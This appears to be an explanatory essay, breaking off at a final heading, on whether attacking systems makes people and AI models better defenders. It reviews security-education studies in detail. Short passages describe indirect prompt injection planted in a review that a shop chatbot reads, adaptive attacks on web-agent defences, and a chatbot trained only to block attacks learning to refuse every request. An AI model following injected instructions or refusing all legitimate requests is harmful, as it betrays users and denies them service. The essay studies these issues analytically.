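# Does attacking other systems make people and AI models better at defending their own?

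## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Many people in computer security believe that a good defender should have experience attacking other systems. For this reason, universities teach break-in techniques to future defenders, contest organisers have teams attack their rivals' machines while guarding their own, and AI laboratories train models to attack in the hope of getting models that resist attack. The claim is about transfer, meaning improvement in one role caused by practice in the other. To test this, researchers must compare a dual-role participant (a person, team or AI model that both attacks others' systems and defends its own) with a specialist, who only attacks or only defends.

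### Where the claim comes from

*Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into It* (Farmer and Venema, 1993) is an early and much-cited statement of the idea that administrators can protect their systems better by trying to break into them. It was posted on 2 December 1993 to Usenet, an online discussion network. Farmer and Venema thought many system administrators knew only of trivial attacks, so they examined a machine as an intruder would, explained why each weakness mattered, and described a defence against it. They also wrote SATAN, a program released in 1995 that probed computers on a network for such weaknesses.

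Nine years later, Arce and McGraw (2004) reported in *Guest Editors' Introduction*, which introduced a magazine issue on attacking systems, that nobody questioned the idea any more, and that administrators who did not regularly use tools like SATAN now risked dismissal themselves. Teaching attacks to students was still disputed. When John Aycock of the University of Calgary announced a course on malicious software in 2003, several security companies protested that no good could come of it. His defenders replied that one has to understand malicious code to fight it. In Arce and McGraw's account, neither side measured how well such students later defended systems.

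Giovanni Vigna was running live exercises in a graduate course at Santa Barbara at about the same time. *Teaching Network Security Through Live Exercises* (Vigna, 2003) describes how the first class split into a red team that attacked and a blue team that detected attacks. The rules barred the blue team from patching flaws or blocking traffic. The red team got into every machine, and the blue team spotted most of the attacks. For the second class, Vigna gave both teams both jobs because the defenders thought they were having less fun and doing more work, reasons that had little to do with learning. The defenders had also written much more sophisticated tools than the attackers, who had downloaded most of theirs. Vigna attributed the sophistication of the defenders' tools mostly to the restrictions on them as a team. Students loved the exercises, but Vigna did not test whether those who had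 played both roles defended better than those who had played one.

That gap is common in the teaching literature. In *Enhancing Cybersecurity Skills by Creating Serious Games*, Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues (2018) call "adversary thinking" essential to setting up effective defences. Students at their university in Brno had to pass a course on attack before they could take the one on defence. As evidence that the courses worked, they report high ratings from ten security staff and the visitors to an open day, but these were ratings of the training games the students had built, not of how well the students could defend a system.

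The cryptographer Bruce Schneier has stated the claim in its most quotable form. *The Security Mindset* (2008) says that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people should think about how things can be made to fail. His example is a company that sells ant farms and mails the ants separately. An ordinary customer is surprised that ants can be mailed, but Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to any address a stranger gave it. Two months later, in *The Ethics of Vulnerability Research* (2008), he turned this mindset into a test of competence. When someone he does not know shows him a security design, he first asks what the designer has broken. If the answer is nothing, he puts the chance that the design is any good at zero.

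Others thought this was bad advice. The security engineer Marcus Ranum argued that knowledge of particular exploits goes out of date as soon as everyone has patched the hole, so the time would be better spent learning to design sound systems (quoted by Dawson in a 2005 mailing-list post, *Re: Hacking: As American as Apple Cider*). Adam Shostack, who wrote a standard book on planning defences, warns that thinking like an attacker "may lead you to focus on the wrong threats", according to IAPP's *Threat Modeling*, a review of the book. In a blog post, *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake* (2016), he grants that defenders must pay attention to what real attackers do but denies that they need to have done it themselves.

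### Threat models

Shostack worries about a defender's threat model, which is an account of what needs protecting, who might attack it and how, and which attacks matter most. In its glossary, the US standards agency NIST defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that covers both "the attack and defense sides" of a system or a piece of data.

A shop might have a chatbot that can look up a customer's address and past orders. The shop needs to protect the address and keep the chatbot working for customers. A stranger typing into the chat window might try to talk the chatbot into revealing the address. Someone else might hide an instruction in a product review that the chatbot will later read, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. A dishonest employee might copy the database without using the chatbot. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues,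 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, sorts attacks along similar lines, by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, the kind of system, and the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens.

Experience of attacking could help or hurt with the last part of the threat model, the ranking. Someone who has spent a month getting chatbots to reveal secrets knows many ways to do it and will close them. But they may also rank conversational attacks above a more serious risk, such as a database with no password. *CTF for education* (Lyu, Dotson and colleagues, 2026) describes an asymmetry in which an attacker needs one way in that works, while a defender has to consider every risk. Practice at attacking therefore does not necessarily teach someone to cover every way in.

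### Contests and kinds of attack

Much of the evidence on people comes from capture the flag (CTF) contests, security competitions in which teams score by extracting secrets, or "flags". In some formats, teams also guard their own flags. In the puzzle format, called jeopardy after the television quiz, teams have no system to defend. The organisers set many separate problems in areas such as cryptography and web security, and teams typically have 24 to 48 hours to solve as many as they can.

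*To Play or Not to Play* (Schneider, Neef and Koch, 2026) describes attack-defence contests, in which every team receives an identical virtual machine running about eight flawed programs. Each team must repair its own copy without breaking what the programs do, while exploiting the same flaws on the other teams' machines, so finding a flaw helps a team both defend and attack. The organisers plant new flags each round, so a team keeps losing points through any flaw it hasn't repaired, typically for about eight hours.

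In a third arrangement, participants first write and submit a program or a defence, then attack what the others have submitted. Participants only defend in some other contests, such as the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States, where student teams keep a small company's network running while volunteers attack it.

What a player's ranking can show depends on the contest format. Attack-defence was the dominant format twenty years ago, but Schneider and colleagues report that jeopardy contests now outnumber it, probably because they are simpler and cheaper to host. Many experienced CTF players have therefore had much practice at attacking systems and little at defending them. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) cites research in which techniques from CTF exercises carried over to real penetration tests (authorised break-ins that look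 for weaknesses), but this is transfer from one kind of attack to another. Rankings have also become harder to interpret because AI agents can now win jeopardy contests, so a high place may reflect the team's software and budget.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which tests protections for AI models that browse the web, gives its adaptive attacker the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not its internal parameters. Its non-adaptive attacker knows nothing about the defence and sends the same pages every time. Giving the attacker this much knowledge follows an old security rule that a defence should hold even against someone who knows how it works. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defences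 for AI systems that look up documents, adopts a corollary from Carlini and colleagues that testing a defence only on attacks that predate it establishes nothing. Such a defence may look strong only because it is unusual and nobody has yet designed an attack against it.

### When the participant is an AI model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of a text, and writes by choosing one fragment after another. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the large set of numbers that training adjusts. An agent is a language model with tools that let it run programs or open web pages.

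In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number, and the training procedure shifts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In self-play, the reward comes from a contest in which the model plays against itself or against opponents trained alongside it. Researchers have trained a single language model as both attacker and defender this way. When both roles use the same set of weights (shared weights), training in one role changes the other even if nobody intends it, which has no close parallel in a classroom.

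Such contests are often zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Go is zero-sum, but security is only roughly so, because a defender must also answer legitimate requests. The shop's chatbot could stop every attack by refusing every request, and training that rewarded it only for stopping attacks would teach it to do this. Another weakness of self-play is that the defender learns from the attacks its opponent tries. If the opponent settles into a few habits, the defender may learn to beat those and little more.

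### What a link between the roles could mean

Suppose that in some contest the best attackers also turn out to be the best defenders. Four quite different facts could lie behind that.

Schneier and the teachers mean that attacking systems teaches people how to defend them. For example, a student who has broken ten login systems builds their own differently.

But defending or building systems could also teach people to attack them. Someone who has written a login system knows which checks are tedious to write and therefore likely to be missing from other people's. Vigna justifies teaching break-ins by saying that the best locksmiths design safes. His comparison fits this explanation at least as well, since designing safes presumably teaches locksmiths how to open them.

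The link could also be a selection effect, in which able people are good at both attack and defence, and attacking did not teach them to defend. Advocates of the claim have partly conceded this. Schneier allows that people may either be born with the mindset or not. Microsoft's *The trouble with threat modeling* (2007), written after the company had asked its product teams to do their own threat modelling, notes that some people are great at thinking like an attacker and others have trouble. If so, a designer who has broken dozens of systems is worth trusting because breaking them revealed a talent, and having an untalented designer break a dozen would not help much.

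Finally, information about attacks may help the defender, whoever gathered it. This is Shostack's position, and it also describes much of what Farmer and Venema did. They broke into systems and wrote up what they found, so an administrator who read their post and closed the holes was safer without having attacked anything. However, they also urged readers to try the methods on their own sites.

The practical advice differs in each case. If attacking itself teaches defence, defenders should spend time attacking. If building teaches attack, attackers should get some building experience. If selection explains the link, that would be a reason to change hiring but not training. If the benefit comes from information, a good written report would help as much as a course and cost less.

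### Evidence that would separate them

Random assignment deals with selection. If chance decides who attacks and who only defends, talent ends up spread evenly between the groups, provided there are enough people. With too few, the groups can be uneven. In his third exercise, Vigna divided the class by surname, A to I against J to Z, which has nothing to do with skill, but the most skilful students still ended up on one team. With only two teams, the split was in effect a single coin toss. Experimenters who work with AI models can avoid this problem by copying one model and training the copies differently, so that talent is equal at the start.

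The order in which participants attack and defend helps show the direction of any effect between them. If everyone in a contest submits a defence before attacking anything, the attack phase cannot have improved those defences. If the stronger defenders then attack better, the cause may be what they learned by building their defences, ability they already had, or attack experience from years before, but it cannot be transfer from attack to defence within that contest.

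Dual-role participants also need to be compared with specialists who have practised only defence, for the same total time. Someone with twenty hours of attack and twenty of defence should defend better than someone with only twenty hours of defence, if only because of the extra practice, so the fair comparison is with someone who has spent forty hours on defence. Another group, which reads about the attacks but never carries one out, would show how much of any benefit came from knowing about the attacks.

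A held-out attack is one that played no part in building or training the defence it is used to test. Without held-out attacks, tests can't distinguish a defender who has memorised answers to earlier attacks from one who understands why they worked. An adaptive attack devised after the defence is finished is an even stricter test, because the attacker looks for whatever the defender overlooked.

### What researchers measure

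Few studies ask participants for a threat model and grade whether it names the right assets, attackers and priorities. Researchers instead measure something easier, such as students' knowledge of security, which a German course trial measured after attack-based and defence-based teaching. Other studies count flaws found or defences still unbroken at the end, or report the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal. A lower rate is better for the defender.

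Each of these substitutes can mislead. The number of flaws someone finds mostly measures their ability to attack, unless they also repair the flaws. A defence may remain unbroken because it is good or because no strong attacker has tried to break it. Arce and McGraw mocked the ready-made security tests of their day as "badness-ometers", because failing one proves a program is bad but passing one proves hardly anything. An attack success rate has the same limitation. If 12 of 100 attempts succeed, that result depends on the attacks as much as on the defence, and a better attacker might succeed 60 times. The rate also needs to be reported with a measure of whether the system still does its job.

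Chance also affects the measured success rate of attacks. A confidence interval is a range calculated from the data to show how precise an estimate is. A 95 per cent interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. If 12 of 100 independent attempts succeed, the interval runs from about 7 to 20 per cent, so another defence that let through 16 of 100 would not be clearly worse.

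A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were really no difference between two groups. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the claim has a 97 per cent chance of being true. In a class of thirty, a large p-value is weak evidence that attack practice made no difference, because a study that small could easily miss a real difference.

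## A German course trial of attack-based and defence-based teaching

Martin Mink taught attack techniques at the universities of Aachen and Mannheim from 2003 and was pleased with how it went. *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit* ("Comparison of approaches for education in IT security"; Mink, 2009), written for his doctorate, tested whether students learned more that way by comparing two short courses, one built around attack exercises and the other around defence exercises. He expected the attack students to understand security better afterwards.

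### How the trial worked

Mink ran the trial twice, first at Aachen in March 2007 and then at Mannheim and Aachen in early 2008. He changed the exercises and tests between the runs, so the two sets of data are not comparable, and he was still analysing the second set when he finished his dissertation. The dissertation results given here all come from the 2007 run.

More than 100 people applied for at most 48 places. Applicants took a knowledge test worth 41 points, and Mink divided those he accepted into a less and a more knowledgeable group, using a cut-off of 20 points. He then randomly assigned the students in each group to one of the two courses. Because he had grouped them first, students in the two courses began with almost equal knowledge. Vigna's split by surname had not achieved this. Mink did not tell the students that they were in a study or that there was a second kind of course.

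Each course lasted three days. Both groups heard the same lectures, which explained attacks and countermeasures, and spent about an hour on exercises after each one. In the session on Unix systems, the attack students practised removing the traces of a break-in while the defence students practised looking for them. In the session on software, the attack students exploited programming errors while the defence students read through programs and corrected them.

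On the last afternoon, all the students took the same practical test. Each played an administrator who had just taken over a company computer and had to secure it. The task sheet listed the company's password rules, the permitted network services and the intended firewall settings. Mink had planted twelve flaws on the machine, including weak passwords, an extra account with full administrator rights, and a rootkit (malicious software that hides an intruder's presence). He had also planted a harmless file that made a scanning program report a second rootkit, to see whether students trusted their tools blindly. The twelve flaws and three configuration tasks were worth 15 points in total, and a partial solution earned half a point.

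This trial comes close to the comparison the question calls for, because both groups spent the same time on security and the defence students had heard about the attacks even where they had not carried them out. A difference in scores between the courses would therefore have suggested that carrying out attacks has a benefit beyond knowing about them. But nobody then attacked the machines, whereas students in a New York class attacked one another's defences. The score measures how many planted flaws a student dealt with, which may differ from how well the machine would have withstood an intruder.

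### The attack course scored slightly higher

The attack course averaged 6.11 points out of 15 and the defence course 5.70. The gap of 0.41 points was smaller than the credit for one partial solution and far from statistically significant (p = 0.529).

That result leaves open whether one course was better. The 95 per cent confidence intervals ran from 5.2 to 7.0 for the attack course and from 4.7 to 6.75 for the defence course. Combined, they give a rough interval for the gap, from 0.9 points in favour of the defence course to 1.7 points in favour of the attack course. An advantage of 1.7 points would matter a good deal, since the average student scored only about 6. Mink would have needed more than 400 students in each course to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of 0.41 points.

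He had about 40 students but gives no exact total. His table of their universities adds up to 42, while the percentages he reports fit a total of 43, with 22 in the attack course and 21 in the defence course.

Mink concluded that the trial had neither confirmed nor refuted his hypothesis and should be repeated. *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education* (Mink and Greifeneder, 2010) describes the result more favourably. Its abstract reports "a tendency in favor of the offensive approach" without stating whether it was statistically significant, so someone who reads only the abstract could easily think the evidence is stronger than Mink's dissertation suggests.

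### Prior knowledge and the written test

The small advantage came entirely from the students who already knew a lot. The table shows each group's average score on the written test, before and after the course, and on the practical test.

| Group | Written test before (of 41) | Written test after (of 41) | Practical test (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack course, more prior knowledge | 26.00 | 30.36 | 6.82 |
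| Defence course, more prior knowledge | 25.82 | 27.82 | 5.96 |
| Attack course, less prior knowledge | 13.18 | 26.00 | 5.41 |
| Defence course, less prior knowledge | 14.00 | 23.10 | 5.45 |

Among the more knowledgeable students, those on the attack course scored 0.86 points higher on the practical test. Among the less knowledgeable students, the two courses produced almost the same scores. Mink suggested that attack exercises may suit people who already know some security and defence exercises may suit beginners. But this variation in the course's effect with prior knowledge, which statisticians call an interaction, was not significant either (p = 0.489). Each of the four groups had only ten or eleven students, and even the difference between the more and less knowledgeable students was not significant (p = 0.145). Prior knowledge very likely affects scores on such a test, so that result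 mostly reflects the trial's small size.

The attack students improved their average score on the written test by 44 per cent (about 8.6 points), compared with 28 per cent (about 5.6 points) for the defence students. Mink did not check whether this difference was significant.

There are two reasons to treat this result with caution. The later questions on the written test were harder and carried more points, and ten of the last twelve are about how attacks, malicious programs or exploitable bugs work, which the attack students had spent more time on. The gains also did not carry over to the practical test. The beginners on the attack course gained nearly 13 points on the written test, more than any other group, but they secured the computer no better than the beginners on the defence course.

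### What the students looked for first

Mink also worked out the order in which students in each course tended to find the flaws, which is the closest he came to measuring their threat models. In the practical test, every flaw was worth one point, so correcting a minor setting earned as much as discovering that an intruder was already inside. But the students had limited time, so what they chose to look for first gives some idea of which threats they considered most urgent.

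For each flaw, Mink added up the positions at which students found it (1 for a student who found it first, 4 for a student who found it fourth) and added 16 for every student who missed it. A low total meant that many students had found the flaw early. The defence students tended to start with weak passwords and unnecessary network services, while the attack students more often started with rootkits. The attack students also found a sniffer, a program that secretly reads network traffic, earlier and more often.

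This is surprising, because the defence students had practised searching for rootkits and detecting sniffers, while the attack students had practised using them. Mink inferred that the attack students were better at judging which threats were real, since malicious software and stolen information are among the greatest dangers to computer systems.

The task sheet may be a simpler explanation. It listed the password rules and the permitted services, so the defence students began with problems they could check against it. The attack students looked for something that was not on the sheet. That could be a valuable habit in a defender, and it is roughly what Schneier means by a security mindset. But it could also be what Shostack warns about, which is that students look first for the attacks they happened to have practised.

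Mink's data do not show which it was. The sheet did not specify who might want to attack the company or what it most needed to protect, so no order of search was clearly right. For example, a weak password on an administrator's account can be as dangerous as a rootkit. Mink's totals also combine how early students found a flaw with how many found it, and he did not test whether the two courses' orders differed by more than chance would produce.

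### Weaknesses of the trial

The defence course ran first, a week before the attack course, and had most of the technical problems. The software that ran the practice machines kept crashing, and the disks filled up. Lectures started late, exercises were cut short, and the class sometimes had no time to go over the solutions. By the second week Mink and his colleagues had learned to prevent the disk problems, and the attack course ran on schedule. Mink also admits that the lecturers spoke better and more confidently the second time.

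Random assignment does not protect against this. Each method was taught to only one class, so anything that affected that class also affected the result for its method. Mink would have needed several classes per method, taught in varying order, to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the class.

The lecturers also knew the hypothesis, and Mink already thought well of attack teaching before the trial. Teachers who expect one class to do better may unintentionally help it. Mink thinks this is very unlikely to have affected the results, because three lecturers shared the teaching and each taught the same sessions in both courses. This rules out one course having better teachers, but all three lecturers could still have shared an expectation that biased their teaching. Mink suggests that future trials use lecturers who do not know the hypothesis, or deliver the lessons by computer.

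Both of these problems would tend to favour the attack course, so its small lead may owe something to them.

The third weakness, which works in the opposite direction, is that the two courses overlapped. Mink found it hard to separate attack exercises from defence exercises, because administrators check their own systems with many of the same tools that intruders use. Students in both courses cracked passwords, scanned the network and installed a rootkit, and they did identical exercises on firewalls and web applications. Mink writes that neither course was clearly offensive or defensive. If attacking does help, giving the defence students so much of it would have hidden part of the benefit. For the 2008 run, he kept password cracking only in the attack course and had the defence students spend longer on password rules.

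Some students never turned up, and others left partway through or missed sessions. The final numbers were probably 22 and 21, so there is no sign that one course lost many more students than the other. The students were volunteers who had applied for a security course, mostly computer science students from Aachen, and they may have responded to attack exercises differently from people who have to take such a course.

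### Changing attitudes

Like other researchers, Mink also asked whether some experience of attacking makes people more careful, which is easier to measure than skill. After the course, 36 per cent of the attack students considered their own computers insecure, against 14 per cent of the defence students. But attitudes in his sample often did not match behaviour. Before the courses, 85 per cent of the students said that protecting their own computer was important or very important, while only about 30 per cent encrypted their data or emails, regularly installed security updates or backed up important files.

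Dalgaard, Janssen and colleagues (2023), in *Security Awareness Training Through Experiencing the Adversarial Mindset*, tried the approach on 34 office workers with no background in computing. A step-by-step guide led each worker through a break-in at a fictional company. They first entered an old application that nobody had updated, then used the outdated passwords they found there to guess a current one. After each stage, the guide explained what had gone wrong. Half the participants finished in 54 minutes or less, including the questionnaires.

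The participants answered questions on a seven-point scale before and after the course. Their intention to follow their employer's security rules rose from 6.13 to 6.44, and their belief that individual employees can make a difference rose from 5.67 to 6.01. Both increases were statistically significant. Their ratings of how likely and how serious a break-in would be rose more, by 1.16 and 1.31 points. They also saw security measures as slightly more of a burden afterwards.

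There was no comparison group, so we cannot tell whether attacking caused these increases. Watching a film of the same break-in, or studying a good account of one for an hour, might have produced similar increases. People who have just seen how dangerous weak passwords are may also give the answers they think the researchers want. Dalgaard and colleagues say that future studies should include a control group and measure what people do. Even if those studies found that office workers chose better passwords, following good advice takes far less skill than securing a system.

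*Effecting mobile security awareness and interest in cybersecurity* (Poe and Chattopadhyay, 2024) describes an experiment that also taught through attacks, in which middle and high school pupils learned about mobile phone security from an app built around hacking. The aim was again to raise awareness and interest, rather than to build skill at defending a phone.

### The argument for starting with attack

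Michael Kranch, who taught at the United States Military Academy, argues in *Why You Should Start with the Offense* (2019) that attack techniques are the best way to teach security, even to students who will only defend. He writes that no earlier research had compared attack-based and defence-based teaching, although Mink had done so ten years before.

He first tries to show that students lose little by learning through attacks. He took 135 core concepts from three established lists of what security students should know and set aside 19, such as communication skills, that a teacher could add to any course. He then went through textbooks, commercial courses and contests to see which of the remaining 116 concepts each approach covers. Attack teaching covered 103 and defence teaching 110, with 97 covered by both.

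The second step is about motivation. Security changes so quickly that much of what students learn will soon be out of date, so Kranch thinks a course should above all produce people who keep learning, and that attack exercises do this better because students find them absorbing and get used to failing and trying again.

The first step is weaker than the totals suggest. Kranch counted the concepts each approach covered, not how well it taught them, and he did not compare students who had learned in the two ways. His count also favours defence teaching on the list for graduates, which matters most for future defenders. Defence teaching covered 43 of the 44 concepts on that list and attack teaching 37. On the list for beginners, attack teaching covered 35 of 38 and defence teaching 33. Defence courses also go deeper into topics such as monitoring a system and recovering from a break-in, which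 are a large part of a defender's job.

Part of Kranch's evidence on motivation comes from research on games in education, including a review of 24 studies across many fields. That research supports teaching through games, which can involve defence as well as attack. According to Kranch, the first games designed to teach security were contests in which student teams only defended. Vigna's defenders did complain of having less fun than the attackers, but they had been forbidden to repair anything.

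Mink's test scores were inconclusive, so he also argued from motivation. He thought attack exercises were more motivating because a single flaw proves a system insecure, while proving it secure is much harder. His recommendation was more modest than Kranch's. He proposed that attack exercises supplement defence teaching, because even a student trained in attack has to know the usual protections and where to apply them.

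## A New York class that wrote defences and then attacks

Unlike Mink's students, those in an introductory security course at New York University in autumn 2013 attacked one another's defences, so each could get separate scores for defence and attack. Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos compared these scores in *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?* (2015) and found that good defenders were also good attackers, but the reverse was not reliably true. They suggested that students may benefit more from courses that stress defence.

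### The assignment

Each student first wrote a reference monitor, a small program that checks every request other programs make to read or change a file. The monitor had to enforce separate permissions for reading a file, overwriting its contents and adding to the end. It had to block everything a program had no permission to do and allow everything else. For example, if a program with permission to overwrite but not to add sent one long piece of data that did both, the monitor had to let the first part through and block the rest. It also had to be fast, which ruled out re-reading the file before every change.

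Two of the three researchers, Cappos and Weiss, had designed the assignment. In *Teaching the Security Mindset With Reference Monitors* (2014), they explain that most security exercises require detailed knowledge of memory, networks or databases, and that they wanted one students could attempt without it. Their first version had a single rule, that no program could make a file begin with the letters MZ, the mark of an old executable format. Students started from a deliberately inadequate sample monitor. It checked each write on its own, so it missed a program that wrote the two letters separately.

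The task is harder than it looks. In earlier classes, about 80 per cent of students wrote monitors with flaws that classmates could find, and most instructors who tried the assignment made mistakes too. Often the monitor's record of a file stopped matching the file, for instance after a failed write. Some monitors kept one record for all files, so opening a second file caused errors.

The New York students had a week to write their monitors. Each student then received the code of all the monitors and had another week to write programs that would get past as many as possible. All 75 students submitted a monitor, and 61 of these worked. The students also submitted 444 attack files. Hooshangi and colleagues threw out those that gave wrong results on the instructor's monitor, which left 325 files from 68 students. They then ran each remaining file against every working monitor, making 19,825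 pairings. An attack succeeded if it got past the monitor or caused an error in it, so a monitor that refused every request would presumably have done badly.

### How the scores work

A student's attack quality is the share of the monitors the student broke with at least one file. A student's defence quality is the share of attacking students who failed to break that student's monitor. The table shows both scores for an invented class of four. Each row shows one student's attacks, and each column shows the attacks on one student's monitor.

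| Attacker (invented) | Ana's monitor | Ben's monitor | Cara's monitor | Dev's monitor | Attack quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | held | broken | broken | broken | 75% |
| Ben | broken | held | broken | broken | 75% |
| Cara | held | broken | held | broken | 50% |
| Dev | held | broken | held | broken | 50% |
| **Defence quality** | 75% | 25% | 50% | 0% | |

Ana broke three of the four monitors, so her attack quality is 75 per cent. Three of the four students failed to break her monitor, so her defence quality is also 75 per cent. Ben's attack quality is 75 per cent too, but his defence quality is only 25 per cent because every student except Ben broke his monitor. Students' attacks on their own monitors count in these scores, and Dev succeeded in breaking his.

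In the real class, attack quality ranged from 23 to 92 per cent, so even the weakest of the 68 attackers broke about 14 monitors. All of them, including those whose own monitors were poor, could have answered Schneier's question about what they had broken.

Defence quality is a generous measure. Even if a monitor scored 90 per cent, about seven classmates would have broken it after only a week's work.

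### How the link can run one way

Hooshangi and colleagues write that students who wrote good defences also wrote good attacks, but that writing good attacks "did not correlate" with writing good defences. Taken literally, these claims can't both be true, because a correlation coefficient measures how closely two scores rise and fall together and is the same whichever score comes first.

The proportion of good attackers who are also good defenders can differ from the proportion of good defenders who are also good attackers. Suppose that a class of 60 has 30 good attackers and 10 good defenders, and that every good defender is also a good attacker. Only a third of the good attackers are then good defenders. The correlation between being good at attack and being good at defence is about 0.45 in both directions.

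Nobody in this class defends well and attacks badly, but 20 students attack well and do not defend well. On a scatter plot with defence on the horizontal axis and attack on the vertical, the lower right corner would be empty and those 20 students would be in the upper left. Hooshangi and colleagues published a plot with these axes, and their claim is best read as a description of its shape.

The paper gives no coefficient for attack against defence and no statistical test of the shape of that relationship. Its only coefficient, 0.63, is for the number of files a student submitted against the quality of the student's attacks. The main finding therefore rests on how a plot looks, and the plot had at most 61 points because only 61 students had a working monitor.

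A plot can also be lopsided because one task is harder than the other or has a higher bar for "good". In the invented class, only 10 students counted as good defenders, so at least 20 of the 30 good attackers could not be good defenders, however closely the two skills were related. Defence was probably the harder half of the New York assignment, because an attacker needed only one flaw.

Some psychologists study plots like this with necessary condition analysis. They measure the empty corner and treat a large one as a sign that a high score on one scale requires a high score on the other. In *Necessity as a Function of Skewness*, Sorjonen, Wikström Alex and Melin (2017) tested the method on 245,000 simulated sets of unrelated scores. Large empty corners still appeared when most scores on one scale were high and most on the other were low. If few students in New York attacked badly and few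 defended well, hardly anyone would have landed in the lower right corner even if the skills were unrelated.

An ordinary correlation can also leave a corner empty. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Questionable necessity effects on suicidal ideation*, propose simulating 1,000 datasets with the same number of people and the same correlation as the real data, then checking whether the real corner is emptier than the simulated ones. Readers cannot run this check on the New York class because the paper on that class does not give the correlation.

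A small sample can also miss rare cases. An earlier study at one American university found that no mathematics or physics student with an SAT mathematics score below about 600 achieved a grade average above 3.5 in their main subject. In *Examining the Existence of Cognitive Thresholds in Highly Quantitative College Courses*, Zhou, Kuncel and Sackett (2024) found eleven students across many universities who had done so, though they considered such students rare enough to call the earlier result replicated. A second New York class might likewise have included a few good defenders who attacked badly.

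### Students who broke their own monitors

Hooshangi and colleagues also marked on the plot which students had submitted an attack that broke their own monitor. Although these students had found flaws that they had earlier overlooked, they typically had very poor monitors, and their attacks were the weakest in the class.

The first half of this result is almost guaranteed, because students can break their own monitors only if the monitors have flaws, and a worse monitor is more likely to be broken by any attack, including a weak one by its author. In the invented table, Dev's attacks were no better than Cara's, but he broke his own monitor because everyone could. It is more informative that the students who broke their own monitors wrote weak attacks. Hooshangi and colleagues took this to mean that these students were the least skilled at security thinking in general.

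However, some of the students who failed to break their own monitors had written sound ones, while others, like Ben, had written flawed ones and could not see the flaws even after breaking many of their classmates' monitors. Hooshangi and colleagues warn against using self-attack to measure ability, because the students had read everyone else's code by then, which may have affected what they noticed in their own.

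Developers still have reason to attack their own programs, because they can repair a flaw they find before release. The students had already handed in their monitors, so finding a flaw came too late to help them.

People may overlook flaws in their own programs because they run out of time to test them. A later study, *Understanding the How and the Why* (Fulton, Votipka and colleagues, 2022), followed 14 student teams who built a program to control a smart home, then attacked other teams' versions while repairing their own. Four teams had not tested their own program thoroughly but wrote comprehensive tests once they were attacking the others, so they evidently knew how to test and had probably run out of time.

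Other flaws came from misunderstanding the rules about who could do what, and more time might not have fixed those. A team that has misread a rule will probably misread it again when it writes the tests. One team edited the faulty part of its program twice without noticing the mistake, and repaired it only after another team had exploited it. Teams had lacked information about these flaws, and repaired most of them once someone had pointed them out. One team then started looking for the same flaw in other teams' programs, so being attacked improved both its defence and its attacks.

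### Should teachers stress defence?

The advice to stress defence does not follow from the New York results, because every student wrote a defence before attacking. A student who wrote a weak monitor but attacked well may have learned a lot about defence in the second week, but students did not write another monitor afterwards. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether attacking teaches defence.

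Because the students wrote their defences first, defending could have helped them learn to attack. The most powerful attacks make this plausible, because they exploited an assumption that many students had made without noticing, such as that only one file would be open at a time. Attacks that tested one feature after another broke fewer monitors. A student who had spent a week deciding how to keep each file's permissions separate would know to check whether classmates had done the same.

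But general programming ability would produce the same pattern. Hooshangi and colleagues found that the monitors that stored permissions separately for each file were also free of simple mistakes. Knowing where to store permissions is an ordinary programming skill, and a student who has it will probably write better monitors and better attacks. Some students had never used Python, the language of the assignment, which would have made both halves harder for them. Effort may also matter, since students who submitted more attack files tended to score higher, even though most of a student's score usually came from a single file. These would all be selection effects, and there is no comparison group to rule them out because every student did both halves in the same order.

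Hooshangi and colleagues say that their experiments do not prove causation. They proposed testing whether students who have written one monitor do better on a second, quite different one. To isolate the effect of attacking, some students would have to practise attacking between writing the two monitors, while others spent the same time on more defence. The original assignment had a third part that came closer to such a test, in which students received an attack that had broken their monitor, repaired the flaw and classified it. Cappos and Weiss do not report how well the repaired monitors withstood new attacks.

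They did measure what students learned from the whole module in 2012, but with multiple-choice questions. Of 21 students who had not known how a program reaches the operating system when a reference monitor is in place, 16 answered correctly afterwards. That is far more than guessing would produce, but the question tested knowledge of a definition, and lectures and reading may have contributed.

Mink's randomised trial, though inconclusive, is better evidence on how to teach than either the New York study or Kranch's later paper, which gave the opposite advice. The New York results are still relevant to how people are assessed. If many good attackers write poor defences, a teacher or employer who wants defenders should test defence directly, whatever the reason for the gap.

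### What later work made of the finding

No one seems to have published a replication. The data for one may exist, since teachers had used the assignment in a dozen classes at four institutions by 2015, and Hooshangi and colleagues analysed only the largest class.

Others have repeated the claim with more confidence than it deserves. *Software-testing education* (2020), a review of research on teaching people to test programs, quotes it as an example of evidence that a teaching approach works. In the quotation, an ellipsis between the finding and the advice replaces the words "While further exploration of causality is needed".

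Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee (2025) note in *Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?* that researchers still know little about what such exercises teach. They watched 15 computing students try to protect a simple game from cheats; the students did not attack anything. Only two had taken a security-related course, but the students still showed parts of a security mindset, such as worrying that a cheat could read the code that generated the game's passcodes. If students' security mindsets differ before they take any security course, some of the link between attack and defence scores in New York may reflect those earlier differences.

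New teaching tools still assume that attacking helps. St. Amour and Tilevich's *Designing a Platform to Train Secure Programming Skills With Attack-and-Defend Exercises* describes a website where students practise both exploiting and repairing flawed code, on the premise that learning to exploit a flaw should make them better at repairing it. Their pilot study asked 15 users for their opinions of the site, and they found it relevant and engaging.

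## The Build It, Break It, Fix It contests

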